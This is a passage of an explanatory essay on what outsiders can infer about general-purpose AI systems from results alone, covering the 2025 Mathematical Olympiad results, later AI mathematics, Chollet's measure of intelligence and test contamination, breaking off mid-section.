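# Can an AI system built with general-purpose techniques be assessed without knowing how it was built?

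## What are general-purpose techniques, and what do we want to infer about a system built with them?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, answering questions and making images. A task-specific system does one defined job, such as playing chess or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Regulators and auditors learned to assess AI on task-specific systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and tests of the past decade assume a system has a known task, which is not true of general-purpose systems.

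*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models. When a company announces a striking result, it may say little about its methods except that they are "general-purpose", and outsiders often have little else to go on. What they can conclude from that description depends on what the methods are.

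### How developers build a general-purpose system

The core of such a system is a model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A computer sets the weights during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. It runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

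The first stage is pretraining. For a language model, the computer hides words in ordinary text and trains the network to predict them. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody has to label the text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A network that learns the narrow task of predicting missing words well on arbitrary text ends up with internal representations of language that are useful for many other tasks. Wang and colleagues treat pretraining as the most distinctive feature of a general-purpose model.

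Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also train models to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about a coffee bean. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and defended it, while a reasoning model considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle before choosing the bean.

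Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Developers can increase it by allowing a longer chain of thought, or by generating many answers and picking one. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, an OpenAI researcher recalled extending the thinking time to hours and seeing "surprising gains".

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or checking steps. Most users interact with a model only through a system that includes a scaffold. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

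None of these techniques is specific to one subject, but each requires the developer to make choices, such as which texts to use, which problems to reward, how many attempts to allow, or which checks to apply. A developer can choose a broad mix of subjects or thousands of programming-contest problems, and can truthfully name the same techniques either way.

### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

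People use "general-purpose" to make three claims, which they seldom distinguish. They may mean that the method is not tied to one task, that the trained model handles many tasks, or that nobody specially prepared the model for the task on which it did well. Any of these can be true while another is false.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, combined a general method with narrow models. The strongest chess programs of its day judged positions by features that human experts had chosen and tuned, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, observed that nobody could carry such programs over to other problems without a great deal of human work. AlphaZero started from random weights and the rules of the game. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move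 (p) and a forecast of the result (v). The program plays against itself, choosing moves by searching through possible continuations, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win), π is the distribution over moves produced by the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. The network learns to predict the result and the move a longer search would choose. The formula does not refer to chess, and with almost identical settings the procedure produced programs that beat the leading ones in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

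However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), the designers also shaped the input by hand for each one, with 17 layers of board information for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Researchers would say it does not transfer, meaning that it does not succeed at kinds of task it was not trained on.

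The claim that a system was built with a general method is rather weak. Developers build nearly all task-specific systems, including loan models, by supervised learning from past cases with known outcomes, and the same method works on tumours. A company that says only that its techniques are general has ruled out little except hand-written knowledge of the task, such as chess knowledge in a chess program.

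Developers can also add special preparation to a general method and a general model. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started from two general models in the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron series and assembled 22,000 programming-contest problems. They fine-tuned both models on worked solutions and added reinforcement learning for the smaller one. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, the smaller model's score rose from 130 to 291 points out of 600. With a scaffold that let it revise its programs based on their scores, it reached 468, above the gold-medal line. The team then adapted the larger model to the 2026 contest, where it scored 535.4 in an unofficial run, compared with 498.27 for the best human. That run took place before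 the problems were public, so contamination (the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data) does not explain the score.

A model fine-tuned for a contest is still general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' criterion, because fine-tuning modifies a model that already has broad internal representations rather than building a new one. But an outsider who took "general-purpose model" to mean that the model had not been prepared for the contest would be badly mistaken.

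A system can also be prepared for a task to different degrees and at different stages. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's models on the 2024 informatics olympiad. o1-ioi, which had extra training on programming and an elaborate hand-designed routine for choosing which solutions to submit, scored 213 points. A later model, o3, scored 395.64 without the routine. The researchers generated about a thousand solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The comparison shows that o3 did not need a contest-specific strategy at the time of use, but not how much programming went into its training. "No special preparation" could refer to either stage.

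Official definitions are of limited help here because they describe the model and don't cover how anyone prepared it for a test. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) combines scale, range of tasks, training on unlabelled data and use as a foundation for other systems in a single definition. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) collects several competing definitions, and one comes closer to covering preparation by requiring a range of tasks "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". But a system could meet this definition even if it was specifically trained for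 the task in the headline.

Some announcements are more exact. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company called the model general-purpose and separately denied that it had trained the model specifically for mathematics, scaffolded it to search for proofs or aimed it at this problem. OpenAI was less exact about the model it tested on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute, not "narrow, task-specific methodology", but Bengio and colleagues list the same model among systems "specialised for mathematical problem-solving". Both descriptions can be right if Wei was referring to the method and Bengio and colleagues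 to how the model was prepared.

### What people infer from a result

Readers of such an announcement want to know what else the system can do, what harm or benefit it may bring, and what the result implies about the pace of AI progress. OpenAI addressed all three questions in a few paragraphs about the Erdős problem. It reasoned from the proof to useful abilities in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, then to a serious role for AI in AI research, and then to the urgency of aligning very intelligent systems, which means getting them to act as people intend. These conclusions may be sound, but a single proof does not support them without further premises about the model.

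The design of a task-specific system settles much of this before anyone runs a test. In a 2024 piece for Brookings, a Washington think tank, researchers who study bias in algorithms gave the example of a loan model, which has fixed inputs, one quantity to predict and an obvious setting. They found it hard to imagine such a model drafting emails or giving medical advice. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same intuition as a quantity. It defines the "degree of freedom in output" as the largest number of values that can vary independently in the output for a given input. This number is small and fixed for a system that sorts cases into categories, but high and impossible to fix in advance for one that generates free text.

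The loan model's design therefore sets an upper limit on each of the inferences. The model can only score applicants, so the only harm it can cause is through bad lending decisions. That harm may be grave, since the model could shut a whole group out of credit, but it is of a familiar kind. A better loan model is evidence of progress only in predicting loans.

A model that generates text has no such bound, because text includes emails, medical advice, working computer code and verdicts on loan applications. Selling the model as a product with one purpose does not restore the bound. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Players found that with the right prompts they could use the game for whatever GPT-3 could do.

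Wang and colleagues explain that a defined task gives testers a target to measure and a limited range of inputs to cover. Without one, testers rely on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions meant to represent broad abilities such as reasoning, but the link between those abilities and performance on a real task is often tenuous. Harm and benefit are even harder to assess because they depend on how people use the system. The Brookings commentary argues that only the companies hold the records that would give a broad picture of this use.

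But the lack of an upper bound is not evidence of ability. As Uuk and colleagues remark, a crude autocomplete program could in principle write a complex report, but it would do so poorly. So we can't infer either an upper or a lower limit on a model's abilities from knowing that it is general-purpose.

Each meaning of "general-purpose" bears on a different inference. A general method matters most for predicting the pace of progress, because other people can apply it to new problems. AlphaZero's success at chess was good evidence that the method would work on other board games, but no evidence that the chess network could play them. A general model matters for predicting what else the system can do, and therefore its potential harms and benefits. The absence of special preparation affects how well one score predicts others. A score of 535 after training on 22,000 contest problems is a poor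 guide to the same model's ability in chemistry. A proof from a model not specialised for mathematics is a somewhat better guide, if the developer's description of the model is accurate, but an outsider cannot check that description by reading the proof.

### Testing, access and development information

In black-box testing, evaluators choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes grades of "grey-box" access in between, such as seeing the probabilities from which a model draws its next word. Development information, by contrast, consists of facts about how a system was made and is used, including training data, methods, code, internal test results and deployment details. The paper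 calls access to this information "outside-the-box" access.

White-box access does not include information about how a system was developed. In Casper and colleagues' breakdown, evaluating the training data or the developer's methods requires outside-the-box access. With black-box testing, for example, anyone could confirm the skill of Ficek and colleagues' contest model at programming problems and try it on other subjects. The team plans to release the weights, which would let outsiders study the network's internal activity or fine-tune it. But the weights do not come with a list of the 22,000 training problems, which outsiders know about because the team wrote a paper.

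Development information can also fail to show how well a system will perform. Someone who knew AlphaZero's algorithm, hardware and 700,000 training steps could not have predicted from these facts that the chess network would overtake the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues had to run games between the two programs to find out.

Evaluators can use both test results and information about how a system was built, so the useful question is what that information adds to testing. Suppose two evaluators have the same test results, but one also knows the training data, the methods and the conditions of use. If that knowledge is worth having, the better-informed evaluator should more often be right about what else the system can do, what harm or benefit will follow and how fast the field is moving.

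## What could outsiders conclude from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Any good mathematician could check the proofs, but hardly anyone outside the two companies knew how the systems had produced them. This makes the episode a good test of what people can work out from a result alone.

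Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each and only pen and paper. Every answer must be a proof, which graders mark out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. In 2025 the contest had 630 entrants from 110 countries. Gold required 35 points, and most of the 72 students who won it scored exactly that.

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, and Google followed on the Monday. Both systems solved the same five problems, failed on the sixth and scored 35. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) compared Google's result with its 2024 attempt, in which two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28. In 2024, experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The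 2025 system read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. OpenAI said that its model had done the same, without tools or internet access.

### What the two companies disclosed

OpenAI published the proofs, but its account of the method came in posts by staff and a later interview. Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute. A colleague, Jerry Tworek, wrote that they "did very little IMO-specific work" and just kept training general models. Noam Brown, who also worked on the project, said that new techniques had made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks".

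Brown's remark is probably the most informative of these. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and for earlier training in mathematics the grader could be very simple. Answers in the AIME, an American school contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one. A proof can run to several pages, and an expert may need hours to mark it. If OpenAI had found a good way to reward proofs, it might be able to use the same method for legal arguments or research plans, which also lack an answer key. But nobody at the company explained how the method worked.

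The team gave further details in *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast. The ideas had begun to come together about six months earlier, and the final push for the Olympiad lasted about two months. The model ran for hours on a problem. The team also ran a lot of computation in parallel, with what Brown called a "multi-agent component", though he declined to say much about it. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said that nothing in the system was "very bespoke to IMO", and Brown said the team had used all of the techniques in other systems or planned to.

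Brown also wrote that the team's recent progress on general reasoning had "involved collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", which would go into future models too. This doesn't contradict Hsu or Tworek, since good mathematical data need not be Olympiad data. But it does mean that the model had some preparation for mathematics, though OpenAI did not specify how much.

Google disclosed more in two sentences. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the team had trained this version of its Gemini model with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The team had also given the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and included general hints on how to approach IMO problems in its instructions. The system ran in a mode called Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions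 at once and combines them. The size of the corpus is unclear, as is whether the model could consult it during the contest. The acknowledgements name 50 experts who provided data and evaluations, which gives a rough idea of the effort involved.

IMO officials marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students', while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark each proof and required them to agree. An official who helps to settle the marks wrote, in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, that the solutions they had read from both companies seemed complete. As far as the official knew, neither company had posted its prompts.

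Outsiders could be confident of the scores, but they had to take the companies' word for nearly everything else, even when the grading was official. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google's 35 points and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects". But *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American, quotes a statement in which Dolinar said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement and whether the results were reproducible. Google's announcement ends with a similar caution. The mathematician Terence Tao went further and declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methodology the company had not disclosed before the contest.

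### Whether the systems were general-purpose

Both systems were general-purpose in the weakest sense, because their methods also work outside mathematics. This was a real change from AlphaProof, which could only write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

It was harder to tell whether the trained models could handle many tasks. They probably could, because Google's was a version of Gemini, a general assistant, and OpenAI described its own as a language model. But outsiders could not test this. OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Google promised a version of its system to mathematicians and later to subscribers, but Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), pointed out that the Deep Think then on sale was not the version that had won gold.

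Google's system fails the test of having no special preparation by Google's own account, although the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the preparation sounded mostly general and slight compared with the years that human contestants put in. Whether OpenAI's system passes depends on whether preparation for mathematics in general counts, since it apparently had little preparation aimed at the Olympiad but, according to Brown, some aimed at mathematics. When OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in 2026, it denied having trained that model specifically for mathematics. Given Brown's statement, the Olympiad team would have had trouble making the same denial.

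The meaning of "general-purpose" also changed as people repeated the term. Wei had applied it to the reinforcement learning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied it to the whole "reasoning system", and a Scientific American news report then described "a general-purpose reasoning model". A reader of that report could easily have concluded that an ordinary chatbot had taken the exam.

### Whether the techniques would transfer

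Marcus and Davis (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the performance "awfully impressive" and judged both companies' systems much stronger than earlier models. But because neither company had explained the improvement, Marcus and Davis saw "little reason to take on faith" that the unknown techniques would work on any other kind of problem. They wanted to know how the companies had trained the systems, whether the training had made them worse at other things, what each problem had cost, and whether the systems could handle other mathematics or science.

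Mowshowitz read the same announcements and came away more impressed. He thought the medal was surprising but "not that big a deal", while OpenAI's method was a very big deal if the company had described it accurately. He was inclined to believe the description, because a lie would probably come out and OpenAI had little to gain from it. But he also wrote that nobody knew how much of this would generalise.

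The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither had direct evidence of transfer in July 2025. Mowshowitz was willing to reason from the developer's description, while Marcus and Davis wanted more specifics from the developer first. Marcus and Davis seem right about the evidence, because the score was compatible both with a technique that improves reasoning everywhere and with one that improves little besides proofs.

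The outputs did give Marcus and Davis one clue about how OpenAI's system was built. Google's proofs read like a textbook, while OpenAI's consisted of clipped half-sentences, with frequent remarks that the argument was on track. OpenAI's solution to the geometry problem ran to more than 300 lines of algebra, while Google's used a classical argument. Marcus and Davis had never seen a language model write the way OpenAI's did. They took this as a strong hint that the system was not a standard one, so they doubted that it had a standard model's breadth.

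Others explained the style differently. Wei said that the team was small and had not worked hard on readability. Burnham thought the text looked like a raw chain of thought and doubted that the style mattered much. Mowshowitz thought the style made OpenAI's claim of a new approach more credible, though he allowed that the model might be losing its generality under heavy reinforcement learning. All of these explanations fit the proofs, but someone who had seen the training could probably have chosen between them easily.

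A further reason for caution, even if everything OpenAI said is true, is that proofs are a rather easy case among hard-to-verify tasks. Mathematicians agree closely on what makes a proof valid, which is why three graders could agree on every problem. Three experts marking a business plan might well disagree. A training method that relies on a clear standard of correctness could do very well on proofs and much less well on tasks without one.

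*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) gave some evidence on transfer in September. It reports that an advanced version of Google's Deep Think reached gold standard at a contest for university programmers, and that this built directly on the Olympiad work. The result is good evidence that Google's methods were general, but weaker evidence about the particular model used at the Olympiad, because a company can reuse its techniques and still retrain the model between projects. Contest programming is also similar to contest mathematics, since both use short, self-contained problems with a definite right answer.

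### How hard the problems were, and how early the result came

Burnham's own argument doesn't depend on knowing about the training. He judged how difficult the problems were using ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On Chen's scale, a 30 is medium-hard, a 40 is hard and a 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What it demands of a person, according to Burnham | What the AI systems did |
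|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight | Replaced the insight with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Trying the obvious thing | Took the same route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through cases | Took the same route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Trying the obvious thing | Took the same route as people |
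| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity and abstraction, at length | Did not solve it |

An IMO normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rated five of the six 2025 problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before in ratings that go back to 2000. The sixth was one of only three problems in that period rated 50. A contest like this can show that a system's ability lies between 25 and 50, but not where in that range.

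Earlier systems were already in that range. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even a commercially available model came close. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four attempts at each 2025 problem. In its best attempts, the model solved problem 3 and earned much of the credit on problems 4 and 5. Marcus and Davis cite the same tests to make the opposite point, because the model averaged only 13 points, too low for a bronze medal. Burnham also mentions a claim that outsiders had since brought Gemini 2.5 Pro to gold level by adding only a scaffold.

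Burnham then read the proofs for signs of anything new. Problem 3, the hardest that the systems solved, gives a divisibility condition that holds for every pair of positive whole numbers. A solver can therefore substitute any numbers that look useful, and most of the difficulty disappears after trying prime numbers, a natural choice. Problem 1 is easier for people, who can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The AI systems took paragraphs of algebra to establish this, which Burnham attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. On problem 6, he inferred from the marks that no language model had found the right number, let alone proved it.

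He did credit the systems with reliability. Each could submit only one answer per problem, and each produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a field where no program could check prose arguments automatically. He thought this reliability mattered well beyond mathematics.

Burnham's case is strong, but his own forecast complicates it. In an article that Epoch AI (2025) published before the contest, he gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, or produce a truly creative solution, and said that solving either problem would at the least be a leap forward in writing proofs. A language model then solved problem 3. Burnham can fairly reply that this problem 3 was unusually easy, since more than 15% of the students solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years. Still, he admitted when the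 news broke that he had not expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon. "We didn't learn much" is best read as a claim about the most difficult reasoning the systems could do, and it has little bearing on generality, which was the part that interested Mowshowitz.

The ratings also measure how hard the problems are for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for students, yet none of the publicly available models in MathArena's tests solved it. Nobody had a list of the problems ordered by difficulty for machines, and that order would be different.

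The score and date of the result also showed that AI progress was faster than expected, regardless of how the systems were built. A median forecast made in July 2021 put the first AI gold medal in 2043. By July 2022 the forecast was 2029, and by July 2024 it was 2026. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 8%, bet against it, and wrote down what he would conclude if he lost. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, or by somewhat less if the system failed on the hardest problems, as both systems did. He could write this without knowing how anyone would build the system.

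### From contest problems to research mathematics

In July 2025, it was unclear whether success in contests would lead to success in research. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the researchers there. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, said the result had "obviously not" put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis "clearly on the horizon".

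Litt was discussing what one result implied, so it is unfair to treat his remark as a famous failed prediction, even though a proof followed sixteen months later. In the same post he called an AI gold medal immensely impressive. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem while good research takes months or years, and he listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data. He added that some or all of these might soon be solved, or might have been solved already. Five proofs of easy or medium difficulty did not make the Riemann hypothesis a foreseeable next step.

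Wei, who knew exactly how the Olympiad model worked, was no more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether AI would be solving the Millennium Prize Problems within a year. These are seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Wei answered that they were "still very far away", because research problems take people about a thousand times as long as Olympiad problems and people had spent whole careers on the Millennium problems. Hsu, who also knew how the model worked, had written that she wouldn't be surprised to see models contributing to original mathematics by the next year, and they did.

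In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the number of pairs one unit apart, among n points, grows only slightly faster than n. It proved that some arrangements have more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Ten months earlier, Marcus and Davis had dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. That judgement now looks much weaker than their point about transfer.

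Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had produced new work in fields from group theory to quantum complexity. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that AI settled a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid motion that same month. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It did not succeed, but along the way it improved on earlier work on a related question.

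The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. It states that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If this is true, the prime numbers follow a certain smooth estimate about as closely as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. That is probably more than people had ever written in the language.

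The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof by the following afternoon, although nobody could have read it in a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code was exactly this statement, and several separate programs then checked the logic of every step, confirming that the proof is correct.

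This is as complete a check as an outsider can make of an AI system's output, but it doesn't show how Anthropic trained Claude, how many attempts failed or how much Alpöge contributed. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alpöge himself as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Dolinar said in 2025 that the IMO could not rule out human involvement or establish how much computation was used. Outsiders are in the same position with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although they no longer have to rely on human graders to know that the proof is correct.

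### Whether the July 2025 technique was responsible

These results settle Buzzard's question. AI progress continued from contest problems to research mathematics in less than a year. Mowshowitz was right to doubt in 2025 that it would stop at hundred-minute problems.

OpenAI's technique may have turned out to be as general as the company claimed, but outsiders can't confirm this from later systems. Wei and Brown both said they meant to build it into later models, and a better way of rewarding long proofs would help with research. But the systems of 2026 differ from the Olympiad model in many ways, and the companies have disclosed little about how they trained them. More computation, better data or some later invention might account for most of the improvement.

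The other companies' results are also evidence against crediting a single technique. Google reached the same score on the same problems in the same week, using an approach that Brown called "a bit different" from OpenAI's, so a company could win gold without following exactly the same method. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a third company's model. The published results are consistent with all three companies having found versions of one idea, and also with several ideas each being good enough once the models were large and had time to think.

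A developer could measure the technique's effect by training two copies of a model that differed only in the technique, then comparing them on research mathematics and on subjects far from it. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they have neither the technique nor the training data.

The training data would matter in any such comparison. Brown had said that the mathematics his team curated would go into OpenAI's future models. Once that material is part of the ordinary training mix, the company can truthfully say that it did not train a later model specifically for mathematics, even though the model was trained on a large and carefully chosen collection of it.

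## Why can the same test score mean different things depending on the training data?

A model's score on a mathematics test depends partly on how much mathematics was in its training data, so OpenAI's curated data matters when interpreting its later models' scores. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build knowledge into a system, can reach any level of skill at a task. Skill at that task alone therefore does not show how well the system could learn anything else.

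Skill at a task is usually good evidence of a person's general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game using abilities that also help with other things. For the same reason, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad is good evidence of a teenager's general ability. It is weaker evidence of a machine's general ability, because a machine can reach the same level in a way no person could.

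### Chollet's measure

Chollet separated a learning system from the program it produces for a particular task. In AlphaZero's case, the learning system is the training procedure and the program is the finished chess network. He attributed skill to the program and intelligence to the learning system, which he scored on each task by roughly this ratio:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

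The full measure averages the ratio over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people care about.

Chollet defined priors and experience in terms of the shortest computer program that would solve the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system contains before it trains on the task. Experience is the relevant information the system receives during training, counting only what is new to it. A fast learner that absorbs all it needs in ten steps gains no experience from the next ninety, while all hundred count as experience for a slow learner that needs them.

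Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when you have only the initial system and the simplest program that gets every training example right. Chollet illustrated this with points on a line. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both, but it mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right, but it is longer. If the simplest rule for the training examples also works on the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero.

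An outsider who tests a system observes only its skill, which is one term in Chollet's formula for intelligence. The formula also includes priors and experience, which are facts about how the developer built the system, and generalisation difficulty, which also depends on those facts. A question that is novel for one model may be routine for another that trained on hundreds like it.

Nobody can calculate the fraction exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and Chollet conceded that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would usually be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and he designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to control for priors and experience. An ARC task typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns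 the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge that Chollet thought people are born with, such as the notion of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. He published 800 of the 1,000 tasks and kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

### Whether it matters how a system got its skill

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier favoured a definition that didn't refer to priors or experience. Chollet quotes their 2007 summary of about 70 older definitions, which describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this definition, a system that performs well across environments is intelligent, however much its developer spent on training data.

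Chollet's main objection to Legg and Hutter is that they wanted a single absolute scale for all possible minds. He thinks any measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks, in practice the ones that matter to people. They agree more than it seems about the role of learning. Chollet notes that a wide enough range of environments would include some that nobody foresaw, and a system could do well in those only by learning. It would be very hard to achieve that just by choosing the right training data. But a benchmark has only a few hundred or a few thousand questions of a familiar type, and developers choose their training data knowing roughly what the questions are like.

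*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts this efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition. Whether an assessor of an AI system should consider skill alone or also the efficiency of acquiring it depends on the question. If the worry is that a model can help an attacker break into computers, its skill matters regardless of how many examples it needed. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task is the whole purpose. The number of examples matters for predicting what else the model could do, or how soon similar systems will succeed in new fields.

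### Copies, near-copies and practice

The crudest way to raise a test score is to train the model on the test itself, which is called contamination. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues measured its effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They pretrained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on text to which they had added up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to uncontaminated ones. At around a hundred copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

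The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.04%, regardless of the model's size or the number of copies. These models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might learn some real mathematics from the same material. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a mathematics test with practically no mathematical ability.

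Rewording the test questions would not expose a model that had trained on reworded copies of them. Developers usually clean their data by searching for runs of words that also appear in the test, which misses problems that have been paraphrased or given new numbers. Researchers call this "soft" contamination. It can happen without a leak, because people often write the same exercise independently. For example, programming websites contain many functions that turn a list of lists into a single list, and a benchmark question that asks for one will match many of them. Questions in the same benchmark also tend to resemble one another, so a model trained on near-copies of some may get better at the rest without getting better at a different test of the same ability.

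A developer can raise a test score without copying the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test in choosing training material. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to pretraining or rewrite documents to look like quizzes. Others try several mixtures of data and keep whichever does best on popular benchmarks, which shifts the training data towards the test even if nobody adds a quiz. Ficek and colleagues' 22,000 programming problems are a clear and openly declared example of training on the test task.

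Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating. They think it is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because people want models that can answer questions. Practice at a task gives a model a real skill, though possibly a narrow one, whereas contamination may give it only the answers to particular questions. Practice becomes a problem when someone compares two models that have had different amounts of it.

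### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to measure how much of language models' apparent progress came from such practice. They tested 56 base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion weights. They used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (multi-step mathematics problems), which were two of the most influential benchmarks from 2022 to 2024.

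They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction examples to pretraining at about that time. To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted this equation to the scores:

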